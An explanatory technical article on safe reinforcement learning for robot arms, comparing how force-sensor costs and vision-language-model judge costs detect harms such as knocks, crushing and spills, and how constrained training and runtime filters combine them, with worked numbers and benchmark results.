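# Combining semantic judge costs with physically measured robot costs

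## What are judge costs and measured costs, and how does training use them?

Safe reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to do a task well while keeping a measure of harm within a limit. For a robot, that measure can come from physical quantities such as contact, force and damage. It can also come from a written rule or an AI model that judges whether the behaviour is dangerous. A robot that works among people's belongings may well need both, and then its designer has to decide how to combine them.

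Suppose a robot arm is clearing a table that holds a mug, a full glass of water and a laptop. Its force sensor detects a collision immediately if the gripper strikes the mug. But when the gripper carries the glass over the laptop, the sensor readings stay normal because the glass hits nothing and the arm is moving as usual. They change only once water spills, which is too late to keep the laptop dry.

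The scene adapts an example from *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). A real Franka arm had to keep a cup of water out of the space above a laptop, but it could carry a dry sponge through it. Whether the same path is dangerous depends on what the gripper holds and what lies underneath.

### Rewards, costs and judges

A robot's policy is the learned rule that turns its observations into actions. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy that takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary language, such as "clear the table", and outputs robot actions. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a VLA as a probability distribution over the next action, given the instruction, the images so far and sometimes the arm's joint positions. Most VLAs learn this distribution by imitating expert demonstrations. Reinforcement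 learning can then refine the policy using a reward for progress on the task and a cost for unsafe behaviour. The cost is a number assigned at a step and kept separate from the reward.

A measured cost is based on contact, force or damage, read from a sensor or a simulator's physics. For the mug, it might be 1 at every step where the force exceeds a set threshold and 0 otherwise. A semantic cost depends on what objects and actions mean. For the glass, it might be 1 at every step where an open container of liquid is above an electronic device.

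A written rule, called a safety predicate, can assign the semantic cost by classifying a single step or a whole trajectory as safe or unsafe. Applying a rule such as "no liquid above electronics" requires first identifying the liquid and the electronics. A simulator already has the names and positions of its objects, but on a real table a perception system has to supply them, and it can make mistakes.

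The alternative is a judge, a model that scores how unsafe a frame or an episode is. The judge is usually a vision-language model, which takes images and text together. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) uses an off-the-shelf vision-language model, without further training, to judge robot navigation. The model rates every camera frame from 0 to 1 on five questions: how close the nearest obstacle is, whether the robot is heading towards it, whether the two are touching, how much of the obstacle is hidden, and how much room remains to manoeuvre. Hand-set weights combine the ratings into a severity score between 0 and 19. The raw scores mean different things on different robots, so Tayal and Nambi fit them to a single safe-or-unsafe label for each episode. This is a form of calibration, which adjusts judge scores to match how often harm occurs.

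One of the five questions is about contact, so a judge can assign a cost to the same bump that a force sensor records. The judge and the sensor will therefore not always cover separate things, as they do in the table scene, where the sensor covers the mug and the judge covers the laptop.

### Maximising reward within a budget

The standard way to train with costs is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). In it the policy $\pi$ maximises its expected total reward $J_R$ while the expected total of each cost, $J_i$, stays at or below a limit $d_i$, the budget for that cost:

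$$\max_\pi \; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_i(\pi) \le d_i \ \text{ for every cost } i$$

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) traces the formulation to Eitan Altman's 1999 work, and *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies it to VLAs. The formulation assumes that at least one policy can meet all the budgets at once. If the glass can leave the table only by crossing the laptop, no policy can move it off the table within a budget of zero for that crossing.

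Most algorithms handle the budgets by folding them into a single expression, the Lagrangian:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \sum_i \lambda_i \,\bigl(J_i(\pi) - d_i\bigr)$$

Each $\lambda_i$ is a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that is never negative. Kushwaha and colleagues describe it as the price of violating constraint $i$. With the multipliers held still, the policy simply maximises reward minus price times cost, which any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can do. After each batch of episodes the algorithm then changes the prices:

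$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda_i + \eta\,(J_i - d_i)\bigr)$$

Here $\eta$ is a small step size. The weight on a cost rises when the cost is over its budget and falls when it is under, but never drops below zero, so the policy never earns a bonus for being safer than the budget requires.

Fixing the weights by hand and subtracting the costs from the reward is simpler, but good weights can be hard to find. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, tried this in a simulated arena, where an agent had to reach a goal while keeping a marker in view and staying off forbidden ground. Two of 49 combinations of weights gave a policy that met both requirements and still did the task well. When they added a third requirement, about running out of energy, none of 343 combinations did. The agent was a video-game character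 and the search grid was coarse, so a robot arm would give different counts, but good weights would probably still be hard to find. They depend on how strongly each requirement interferes with the task, which nobody knows before training.

### Two updates, with numbers

Suppose the arm has three ways to carry the glass off the table. The shortest route brushes the mug: reward 1.00, measured cost 0.6, semantic cost 0. Another passes over the laptop: reward 0.90, measured cost 0, semantic cost 0.5. The longest stays clear of both objects: reward 0.85 and no cost at all. These figures are invented. The budget of 0.2 for each cost and the step size of 0.05 are the settings of *SafeDojo* (2026), a method that trains a VLA for a Franka arm inside a learned video model. (The cost in *SafeDojo* is a predicted probability of contact, averaged over the 16 riskiest steps, so it stands in for a force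 reading without being one.)

Suppose the weight on the measured cost, $\lambda_m$, starts at 0.16 and the weight on the semantic cost, $\lambda_s$, starts at 0. The mug route is then worth 1.00 − 0.16 × 0.6 = 0.904 and the laptop route is worth 0.90, so the policy takes the mug route.

| Batch | Route taken | Measured cost | Semantic cost | $\lambda_m$ afterwards | $\lambda_s$ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
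| 1 | past the mug | 0.6 | 0 | 0.16 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.18 | max(0, −0.01) = 0 |
| 2 | over the laptop | 0 | 0.5 | 0.18 − 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.17 | 0 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015 |

The first update lowers the value of the mug route to 0.892, so in the second batch the arm avoids the mug by swinging the water over the laptop. With a force sensor alone, training could stop there, because the arm no longer touches anything. The semantic cost lowers the value of the laptop route. After the second update, that route has a value of about 0.893 and the mug route 0.898, so the policy switches back to the mug route.

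If every batch follows whichever route currently scores best, the Lagrange multipliers need roughly two dozen more updates to reach about 0.25 and 0.10, where the clear route can compete. A real policy shifts gradually instead of jumping between routes, but it does swing back and forth in practice, and Tayal and Nambi list this among the known weaknesses of Lagrangian training. Budgets of 0.2 also don't rule out the risky routes altogether, since a policy can mix them with the clear one so that its average costs equal the limits.

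### A budget holds only on average

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the example of a policy that runs 100 episodes, 90 with zero cost and 10 with a cost of 100 each. The mean is 10, well within a budget of 25, even though one episode in ten has a cost four times the budget. The multiplier update depends only on the mean, so it is the same for this policy as for one with a cost of 10 in every episode. At the table, this could mean 90 runs with zero cost and 10 in which the glass hangs over the laptop for 100 steps.

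Tetteh and Fleming trained policies with five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks and found that the worst 10% of episodes had an average cost between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Most of the policies also exceeded the budget on average. On the one task that all five algorithms attempted, three had mean costs of 47 to 52 against a limit of 25. Only one policy met the mean budget, with a mean cost of 19, but its worst 10% of episodes averaged 139. It also barely performed the task, with a return of 2.9 compared with about 25 for the best policies. These results show that a policy can meet its mean budget and still have episodes that far exceed it, and that Lagrangian training does not reliably meet even the mean budget.

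Under tighter constraints, the navigation policies' return fell sharply towards zero, and their worst episodes still went far over budget. In simulated locomotion, however, several methods brought the worst episodes within budget while maintaining return. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that this works when episodes that are both safe and productive are common enough to learn from. If so, the table-clearing arm's results would depend heavily on how often the clear route is open.

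*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a stricter requirement than an average limit: every episode must stay within budget with probability one. Kushwaha and colleagues describe an even stricter one, a limit at every step, and give the example of motor torque, where exceeding the limit once can ruin the hardware. An average limit is sensible for light taps on a mug, which each do little damage, but it suits the laptop badly because a single spill ruins it.

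### Training costs and runtime filters

Limits that apply at every step are hard to learn, and Kushwaha and colleagues note that engineers often enforce them with a safety filter outside the policy. While the robot is operating, the filter checks each action the policy proposes and replaces any that would break a rule. A training cost shapes the policy only during learning. Once the arm is in someone's kitchen, the cost and its multiplier can't block an unsafe action, such as moving a glass of water over a laptop.

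In Brunke and colleagues' system, a language model receives a list of the objects on the table and the name of the object in the gripper, and returns rules such as "not above the laptop". Forty-five times a second, a filter finds the joint velocities closest to the commanded ones that satisfy those rules and the usual collision limits. In an experiment, a person steered the arm by remote control while it held a cup of water near a laptop and books. Without a filter, the arm broke at least one rule in 59.4% of time steps. A filter based only on geometry reduced this to 41.9%, and the full filter reduced it to zero.

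That zero counts violations of the rules the filter itself was enforcing, over five trajectories, so it shows that enforcement worked, not whether the rules were right. In a separate test on more than 50 known constraints, the language model found 99% of them, but only 60% of the constraints it proposed were correct. A filter enforces a false rule as strictly as a true one. In training, an occasional false alarm is only one noisy number among thousands, but a judge that makes the same mistake every time will teach the policy to avoid something harmless.

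A filter also has to stay in place. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) notes that the guarantee covers only the filtered action, so the underlying policy is no safer once the filter is removed. Tayal and Nambi deploy their trained policy without a filter, so its safety depends on what it learned.

Training and runtime filtering can work together. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) studies a filter that runs both during and after training, and cites earlier studies reporting that a policy that doesn't account for its filter may keep attempting the actions the filter blocks. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the remaining cost budget to set the highest cost allowed for the next action.

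### What the designer has to choose

A CMDP can have any number of costs, and its definition doesn't specify where they come from or how they relate. A force reading in newtons and a judge's score between 0 and 1 have no common unit. The designer might combine them into one cost, keep them separate, or use them in different parts of the algorithm. For instance, in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) left a simulator's collision cost unchanged and added an image model's score to the multiplier update.

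Training can set one limit on a weighted sum of the costs or a separate limit on each. Under a single limit, an arm that never touches the mug can incur more cost above the laptop before reaching the limit. Training may also count one accident twice when the costs overlap. For example, if the arm knocks the glass onto the keyboard, the sensor records the impact and the judge reports the spill.

When the judge's estimate of whether the glass is full is uncertain, the designer could set the cost according to the judge's best guess or set it higher for safety. On some steps, the judge will report danger while the sensor reads nothing, or the sensor will record a hard knock in a frame that the judge scored as safe. The designer also needs a rule for these conflicts, which may give one signal a veto, allowing it to forbid an action regardless of the other signal.

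## What does each kind of cost detect, and what does it miss?

Whether the semantic and measured costs should share a budget, or one should be able to block an action by itself, depends on what each can detect. A force sensor can't detect water above a laptop, and a camera can't measure how hard a gripper is pressing. "Measured cost" also covers several quantities, which can rank the same two accidents in opposite orders.

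### Five measured costs

Let $F_t$ be the size of the contact force at sensor reading $t$, in newtons (one newton is about the weight of a small apple), and let $\Delta t$ be the time between readings, in seconds. The table below applies five costs to two invented contacts. In the first, the gripper knocks a mug with 200 N for 0.01 seconds. In the second, it presses on the mug with 40 N for three seconds. The force limit $F_{\max}$ is 50 N, and the policy chooses ten actions a second.

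| Cost | Formula for an episode | Unit | Knock | Press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary contact | $\sum_k \mathbf{1}[\text{contact during action } k]$ | actions | 1 | 30 |
| Peak force | $\max_t F_t$ | N | 200 | 40 |
| Force above a limit | $\sum_t \max(0,\, F_t - F_{\max})\,\Delta t$ | N·s | 1.5 | 0 |
| Impulse | $\sum_t F_t\,\Delta t$ | N·s | 2 | 120 |
| Damage | $D_{\text{end}} - D_{\text{start}}$ | whatever $D$ counts | depends on the mug | depends on the mug |

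The knock is the worse accident when measured by peak force or by force above the limit, but the press is 30 times as bad by binary contact and 60 times as bad by impulse. A designer who picks one of these formulas is therefore also judging which accidents matter.

Binary contact is the simplest cost to collect, and *SafeDojo* shows how much its meaning depends on how it is added up. Before any reinforcement learning, its simulated arm touched the obstacle in 38% of episodes when moving a milk carton to a basket and in 48% when moving a bowl from a small dish to a plate. The average number of simulation steps in contact differed far more, at 1.06 for the carton and 51.92 for the bowl, or about 3 and 108 steps per colliding episode. Under a budget on contact steps, the bowl task would look roughly fifty times as dangerous, and neither count measures how hard the arm was pushing.

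Peak force is hard to constrain in a CMDP because a budget limits a sum over steps, while a peak is a maximum. One solution is to set each step's cost to the amount by which its force exceeds the highest force so far, or to zero if it doesn't, so that the costs add up to the peak. But after one hard knock, any softer knock later in the episode adds no cost.

A fuller description of safe contact combines several limits. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, recommend limits on the force, its rate of change and its impulse, with separate values for fragile surfaces and for different phases of a task. The rate of change, $(F_t - F_{t-1})/\Delta t$ in newtons per second, distinguishes a knock from a press within the first few readings.

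Damage is closest to what the owner of the mug cares about. $D$ might count broken objects or add up repair bills. In a simulator, though, objects break only if somebody has written a rule for it, and if the rule is "a glass breaks above 80 N", the damage cost is just a force limit. Changes of state, such as a glass lying on its side, are easier to detect because the simulator already tracks every object's position. On a real robot, a person usually has to inspect the table after the trial and give the whole episode one label, so the learning algorithm must work out which of several hundred actions did the harm. The inspection can also miss some damage, since a laptop with water under its keys may not fail until the next day, after the episode has been labeled harmless.

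### Where the readings go wrong

The knock in the table lasts a hundredth of a second, and the policy acts every tenth of a second. If the cost uses only the latest force reading at each action, it has a one in ten chance of including the knock. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), guidance from the German statutory accident insurers on robots that work beside people, says collision signals contain frequencies up to 100 Hz. It specifies at least 1,000 readings a second, followed by a filter that removes faster fluctuations. That gives a hundred readings for each action, and the cost should use their maximum or sum, depending on the formula.

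A single false spike from noise can set the peak force for a whole episode. It hardly changes the impulse, but because $F_t$ is never negative, small errors in the impulse accumulate instead of cancelling. An average error of 1 N over a one-minute episode adds 60 N·s, thirty times the impulse of the knock. Ignoring readings below a few newtons fixes this but misses gentle touches.

Locating the contact is harder. A wrist sensor measures the total force on everything beyond it, so 40 N against the mug and 40 N against the table produce similar readings. The total includes the weight of whatever the gripper holds, which the software has to subtract. The sensor barely registers a collision with the forearm, which is on the other side of the wrist. It also barely registers a squeeze between the fingers, because the two forces are equal and opposite, so the gripper could crush a paper cup while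 the wrist reading stayed almost flat. Torque sensors in the joints help detect forearm collisions, and sensors in the fingers help detect squeezing.

A simulator locates contact easily because it lists every pair of touching objects by name, but its force values are less reliable. Many physics engines let two objects overlap slightly, then push them apart with a force that depends on the stiffness and time step the designer chose. The same collision can produce a different peak force when the settings change, and an object at rest can flicker in and out of contact. Impulse tends to be steadier because, in a free collision, it equals the change in momentum regardless of the shape of the force curve. A limit in newtons that works in simulation may need new measurements before it can be used on a real arm.

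### How much force is safe for a person?

Industrial safety standards set numerical limits on a robot's contact with people. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people, lists limits by body region in a table that DGUV reprints. When a body part is clamped against something, the force limit is 65 N on the face, 140 N on the hands and fingers, and 220 N on the thighs and knees. For a free impact, where the person can draw back, the limits double from the neck down, so the limit for a hand is 280 N. This allowance doesn't apply to the skull, and DGUV tells designers to lay out the workspace so that the robot can't reach anyone's head.

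The table also limits pressure, because a corner hurts more than a flat panel at the same force. On the back of the hand, the limit is about 200 N per square centimetre. A clamping force of 140 N, which is exactly the force limit, stays within the pressure limit when spread over one square centimetre, but over half that area it produces 280 N per square centimetre and exceeds it. A wrist sensor can't distinguish these cases without information about the shape of the contact surface.

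The limits come from two kinds of evidence. According to DGUV, the pressure values mark the point where pain began in tests on 100 people, while the force values come from a review of 180 publications and aim to prevent even minor injury. Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute, instead gives the onset of pain as the criterion for the whole table. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* describes the 2016 limits as preliminary and earlier experiments on people as too few to replace them. The limits are better than guesses, but too uncertain to justify treating 139 N as safe and 141 N as dangerous.

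A safe force depends on the body part for a mechanical reason too. Suppose a moving mass $m$ strikes a body part at speed $v$, and the body part stays in place and gives like a spring of stiffness $k$. All the energy of motion goes into the spring, and the peak force is

$$F_{\text{peak}} = v\sqrt{mk}$$

DGUV's measuring device uses springs of 10 N/mm for the abdomen, 75 for the hand and 150 for the forehead. With an effective mass of 2 kg moving at 0.25 metres per second, the formula gives about 35 N on the abdomen, 97 N on the hand and 137 N on the forehead. The same movement is far below the free-impact limit for a hand and above the forehead's limit of 130 N. (This leaves out padding and any movement of the person, both of which would lower the force.)

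The 2025 revision of ISO 10218-2, the standard for industrial robot applications, includes most of the 2016 specification. Its British edition, BSI's *Robotics* (2025), puts the contact limits in Annex M, which is labeled informative, meaning it is guidance rather than a requirement. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy, reports that the revision still separates pressure limits from force limits and clamped contact from free contact. The values above come from the 2016 table, so anyone setting limits now should use those in Annex M instead.

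Neither document covers a robot arm in a home kitchen. The 2025 standard excludes consumer products and service robots and assumes that everyone near the machine is a working adult, so it has no values for a child's hand. Its values are still a reasonable starting point for a home robot, but they would need wide margins.

There is no comparable table for mugs and laptops. Zhang and colleagues give 5 N as an example limit for a cable, a small fraction of the force a hand can tolerate. A force cost that protects both the hand and the cable needs a limit that varies with the object touched, $F_{\max}(\text{object})$, and a force sensor alone can't identify the object. So even the simplest measured cost may depend on the same error-prone object recognition as a semantic cost.

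### What a judge can and can't tell from images

A judge can assign a cost before anything happens, but it can't detect force or heat from an image. A gripper resting on a mug and one pressing on it with 100 N may look the same, as may a cold hob and a hot one. The arm also often blocks the camera's view of the point of contact. A second camera helps, but the inside of a closed gripper remains hidden.

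*HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is one of the more direct tests of judges on household robots. It uses 438 videos of robots doing something dangerous around the home, some from a physics simulator and some from a video-generation model, excluding generated clips that broke the laws of physics. In each clip, annotators marked when the dangerous movement became visible, when it could no longer be stopped, and when the harm occurred. The models, which had no extra training, received ten frames a second in two-second windows and had to answer "safe" or give the time of the hazard. An alarm counted as well timed if it came after the danger became visible and at least 0.2 seconds before the movement became unstoppable.

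| Judge | Raised an alarm at any time | Alarm too early | Well timed | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 75.1% | 37.9% | 13.9% | 29.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 93.6% | 66.9% | 14.8% | 9.6% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 97.0% | 53.9% | 22.2% | 8.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 51.4% | 10.7% | 7.3% | 55.5% |

(The remaining alarms came between the deadline and the harm. Alarms after the harm appear to count as missed, which is why the first and last columns can add up to more than 100%.)

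The first column overstates how well the judges detect hazards, because every clip contains one and a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 100%. InternVL3.5-8B had the best overall score of the models tested, but more than half of its alarms came before any hazard was visible. These models date from 2025 or a little later, and newer ones may do better.

The rate of alarms in episodes where nothing goes wrong matters most for training, but Pu and colleagues didn't measure it. Most steps of most episodes are safe, so even a low rate produces many false alarms. In an episode of 240 steps with 5 dangerous ones, a judge that catches all 5 and wrongly flags 5% of the rest assigns about 12 units of cost to safe steps and only 5 to dangerous ones. The policy would then learn mainly from the judge's mistakes. Early alarms have a similar effect. They put the cost on the approach to an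 object instead of on the dangerous part of the movement, so the policy may learn to avoid objects it is supposed to pick up.

The errors also vary considerably by model. On the same clips, Claude Opus 4.1 was early about six times as often as Qwen3-VL-4B, which missed more than half the hazards. When Pu and colleagues asked for a severity rating, smaller models tended to exaggerate the danger and some medium-sized ones understated it. Random sampling or rewording the question can also change a single model's answer. Averaging repeated answers reduces only the variation from sampling.

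Failures often came from overlooking a relevant object. Pu and colleagues' error analysis found this at a rate of 64.8% for one Qwen3 model. A judge that doesn't notice the glass can't tell that it is above the laptop.

Vision-language models can miss hazards that lack obvious visual signs. *iSafetyBench* (2025) tested eight models on videos of industrial work. The four best scored 55% to 65% on visually obvious hazards, such as fires and explosions, but below 30% on subtler ones, including accidents during lifting and manual handling. These weren't robot images, so the percentages won't carry over directly. The pattern still suggests that a model judging a table-clearing arm could miss the danger of a full glass above a laptop, because the scene looks ordinary.

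#### How often should the judge run?

Pu and colleagues report that household hazards often unfold within a second, so a judge that receives one frame a second can miss them. They tested several frame rates in their own system, in which a small model monitors the video continuously and calls a larger one when its confidence is low. The system scored 23.5 out of 100 at one frame a second, 25.0 at five and 24.9 at ten. The gain from more frames is small compared with the remaining distance to 100, which suggests that understanding the scene is a bigger obstacle than the frame rate.

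A longer history may help more than a larger number of frames. To save time, the larger model received only the last two frames, and in one case it missed a hazard because the evidence had appeared earlier. The same could happen with the glass if the camera shows that it is full when the gripper picks it up, but the fingers then hide the water for the rest of the trip.

The system took 3.1 seconds to respond, about half the time of a larger model working alone. In that time an arm moving at 0.25 metres per second travels more than three-quarters of a metre, so this judge couldn't stop a movement already under way. The delay is less of a problem in training, because the judge can score a recording after the episode ends, but scoring 240 frames one after another at 3.1 seconds each still takes over 12 minutes. Designers can score several frames at once or skip some, though skipping again risks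 missing something brief.

### Predicting contact before it happens

*SafeDojo* uses a contact probability as its cost, which doesn't fit neatly into either the physical or the semantic category because it is neither a sensor reading nor a model's judgment of what the objects mean.

The policy trains inside a world model, a learned video model that compresses recent frames into an array of numbers. A small network takes this array and the policy's next eight proposed actions, and predicts the probability that the arm will touch the obstacle during each action. The network learned from 1,500 simulated trajectories for each group of four tasks, half of them with collisions. Each step was labelled as touching or not touching using the simulator's contact record.

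So the network predicts a future binary contact cost, and it misses the same things that cost misses. *SafeDojo* acknowledges that its labels leave out contact force and distance from the obstacle. The network cannot rate brushing a sponge as less serious than striking a wine glass, and it misses the danger of water above a laptop because there is no contact to predict.

On trajectories held back from training, the network's area under the ROC curve was between 91% and 97%. This is the chance that a randomly chosen step with contact receives a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen step without. The result is good, but it shows only that the network puts steps in roughly the right order, not that contact follows 20% of the time when the prediction is 0.2. For the task that *SafeDojo* examines most closely, the trained policy had an average predicted cost of 0.101, about half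 its budget of 0.2, but it touched the obstacle in 28% of simulated test episodes. The predicted cost is an average over the 16 riskiest steps, while the 28% counts episodes with any contact at all, so the budget can't be read as a collision rate.

The prediction seems useful for training. On that task, removing the contact network cut the share of episodes that finished without touching the obstacle from 48% to 38%, though both versions started from a less favourable cost weight than the final policy. On a real Franka arm, the full method completed 35 of 50 trials without touching a box in its path, compared with 18 of 50 for SafeVLA. None of the training data included a real collision, so this is some evidence that the learned avoidance carries over from simulation. The evidence is thin, with ten trials per task, and it concerns the whole method rather than the accuracy of the predictions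 on a real arm. Errors in the imagined video can also build up over a long movement, making later predictions less reliable.

### Which signal registers which harm?

The entries in this table are deductions from how each signal works, not test results. They assume that force sensing covers the part of the robot in contact and that the contact predictor is like the one in *SafeDojo*.

| Harm | Contact and force | Damage | Judge | Predicted contact |
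|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard impact on a mug | At impact; peak force shows it best | At once if the mug shatters, later for a hidden crack | Possibly during the approach; can't grade the force | Before the action, with no estimate of force |
| Slow crushing of a hand against the table | Contact and impulse from the first touch; force above a limit only once the limit is passed | After the injury | When the hand is visibly trapped; pressure stays invisible | Before the first touch, but no sign of the growing load |
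| Spill near electronics | Nothing while the glass is above the laptop | After the spill, perhaps a day later | While the glass is above the laptop, if both are in view | Nothing, unless something touches the obstacle |
| Contact with a hot surface | An ordinary touch, with no sign of heat | After something burns or melts | Before contact if there is steam or a glow; otherwise only if the context suggests heat | Before contact, if the training labels include that surface |
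| Gentle touch on a wet painting | Binary contact at the touch, if the sensor is sensitive enough; very little force | On inspection, as a smudge | Before or during the touch, if the judge has the rule and a clear view | Before contact, if the training labels include the painting |

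## How can a judge's verdict and a sensor reading be joined?

A table-clearing arm needs both signals because a force sensor registers nothing when a full glass passes over a laptop, and a judge can't grade the force on a mug. The simplest ways to join them are to add the two costs, use the larger one, or apply a cost only when both signals are present. The designer can also have the judge set a force limit to check the sensor readings against, or train the arm on the judge's scores alone after adjusting them to fit the harm that sensors or inspections recorded.

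To compare these options, let $m$ be 1 at a step where the force sensor reports contact and 0 elsewhere, and let $v$ be the judge's verdict, 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. $F$ is the contact force in newtons, and $\rho$ is the judge's severity rating, from 0 to 19. Consider three moments at the table:

- The gripper knocks the mug with 60 N. The judge rates the frame 12 and calls it unsafe.
- The gripper carries the full glass over the laptop and touches nothing. The judge rates the frame 8 and calls it unsafe.
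- The gripper presses on a dry sponge with 60 N. The judge rates the frame 2 and calls it safe.

The judge has also set force limits of 20 N for the mug and 100 N for the sponge. All these numbers are invented.

| Form | Cost at one step | Mug | Laptop | Sponge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, both weights 1 | $w_m m + w_s v$ | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Maximum | $\max(m, v)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Conjunction | $m \times v$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
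| Judge-set limit | $\max(0,\ F - F_{\max}(\text{object}))$ | 40 N | 0 N | 0 N |
| Calibrated judge, $a = 0.5$, $b = -5$ | $\sigma(a\rho + b)$ | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.02 |

In the last row, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$ turns any number into a probability. The sum and the maximum both penalize pressing the sponge, which is harmless. The conjunction and the judge-set limit avoid this mistake, but they don't penalize holding water above the laptop. The calibrated judge ranks the three moments sensibly, but only because the invented ratings were sensible.

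### Adding the costs or taking the larger

The weights in a sum act as an exchange rate. With $w_m = 1$ and $w_s = 3$, one step above the laptop adds as much to the total cost as three steps of contact. The weights also have to correct for different units, since a force in the hundreds of newtons would otherwise outweigh a score between 0 and 1.

When both signals are 0 or 1, a simple identity links the first three rows of the table:

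$$m + v = \max(m, v) + m v$$

The sum and the maximum therefore differ only at steps where both signals fire. The knock on the mug has a cost of 2 under the sum and 1 under the maximum.

A maximum makes sense when either signal alone is reason enough to avoid an action. Similarly, the runtime filter of Brunke and colleagues changes an action if it would break either a semantic rule or a collision limit. With graded costs, though, a maximum needs a common scale as much as a sum does. If one cost is 60 (in newtons) and the other is 0.7, the maximum is always the force. Reducing the smaller cost also doesn't benefit the policy until the larger one has fallen below it.

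The total also depends on whether the designer takes the maximum at each step or over whole episodes. Suppose the arm touches the mug for one step early in an episode and later holds the glass above the laptop for five steps. Adding up the larger cost at each step gives 6, while taking the larger of the two episode totals gives 5 because the contact with the mug isn't counted.

A maximum misses fewer harms than a conjunction, but it assigns a cost to more safe steps. Suppose the sensor reports a false contact on 1% of safe steps and misses 10% of real knocks, while the judge raises a false alarm on 5% of safe steps and misses 30% of real knocks. If the errors are independent, the maximum assigns a cost to about 6% of safe steps and misses 3% of knocks, while the conjunction assigns a cost to only 0.05% of safe steps but misses 37% of knocks. These figures apply only to harms that both signals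 can detect. The conjunction always misses harms that only one signal can detect, such as the glass above the laptop.

### Charging only when the object is dangerous and the robot touches it

Zhang and colleagues, in *SafeVLA*, use costs with this both-conditions structure to train a VLA in simulation. They write each cost as a safety predicate. A state-action predicate looks at a single step and multiplies three conditions, each worth 1 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't:

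$$\phi = P_s \times P_a \times R$$

$P_s$ is a condition on the state $s$, $P_a$ is a condition on the action $a$, and $R$ is the relation between them that creates the risk. The robot incurs a cost only if all three hold. For dangerous equipment, this means that a hazardous object is present ($P_s$), the action interacts with it ($P_a$), and the interaction is unsafe ($R$).

A trajectory predicate evaluates several moments together and returns "unsafe" when certain events have all occurred in a specified order. In a blind-spot collision, for example, the robot sees an object, loses sight of it, and then drives into it. No single frame contains enough information to identify this mistake.

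The appendix gives pseudocode for five predicates:

| Predicate | Type | What the situation must be | What must happen physically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | State-action | Few reachable points nearby | The robot collides |
| Dangerous equipment | State-action | The object is on a list of hazards, such as a handsaw | The object's state changes and the robot is touching it |
| Blind spot | Trajectory | The object was in view earlier but isn't now | The robot collides with it |
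| Fragile collection | Trajectory | The object is in a dense cluster | A clustered object's state changes and the robot is touching it |
| Critical point | Trajectory | The object is so unstable that a tiny push moves it | The object's state changes |

The pseudocode is narrower than the descriptions in some places and broader in others. The description of dangerous equipment forbids any interaction, but the code checks only objects whose state has changed, so the robot could apparently brush against a handsaw without penalty if the saw didn't move. The fragile-collection code groups movable objects by position and never checks whether they are fragile.

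None of this uses a vision-language model. The simulator identifies every object and contact, and the list of hazards is fixed in advance. To find unstable objects, the code pushes every object in the scene slightly, runs the physics forward, records which ones moved and puts everything back. On a real table, a judge would have to estimate from an image which objects are unstable. None of the five predicates would penalize holding a glass above a laptop, because nothing has collided or changed state.

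A violation of a state-action predicate incurs a cost of 1 at the step where it happens. For a trajectory predicate, the cost of 1 falls on the last step of the unsafe sequence, even if the mistake came earlier. In a blind-spot collision, for example, the robot incurs the cost when it hits the object, not when it turns its camera away. Zhang and colleagues leave it to future work to find a better way of assigning the cost.

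#### Results against a task-only policy

The training and test scenes were simulated homes, and the robot was a wheeled base with an arm. It had to find an object (Safety-ObjNav), pick one up (Safety-PickUp), or do both (Safety-Fetch). Each task had 171 to 200 test scenes. The main comparison was with FLaRe, which starts from the same imitation-trained model but uses reinforcement learning only to improve task success. A variant, FLaRe-RS, subtracts the safety costs directly from the reward.

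| Task | SafeVLA success | SafeVLA cost | FLaRe success | FLaRe cost | FLaRe-RS success | FLaRe-RS cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-ObjNav | 0.865 | 1.854 | 0.822 | 12.356 | 0.750 | 4.755 |
| Safety-PickUp | 0.928 | 0.372 | 0.912 | 7.076 | 0.918 | 7.496 |
| Safety-Fetch | 0.637 | 8.084 | 0.605 | 43.364 | 0.450 | 18.190 |

The cost is the average number of violations per episode, added up over all types of constraint. It fell by between 81% and 95% relative to FLaRe, and success rose slightly on every task. The headline reduction of 83.58% equals the fall in the three tasks' combined cost, so it mostly reflects Safety-Fetch, where FLaRe had the most violations. Even after safety training, the robot still averaged about eight violations per episode on that task. (A second table in the same paper puts this cost at 8.984 instead of 8.084, which wouldn't change the comparison much.)

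The improvement persisted in scenes designed so that every policy would fail the task. SafeVLA averaged a cost of 2.20 there and FLaRe 71.68, mostly from risky behaviour such as repeated collisions. SafeVLA had evidently learned to avoid violations in general, not only those that interfere with finishing a task.

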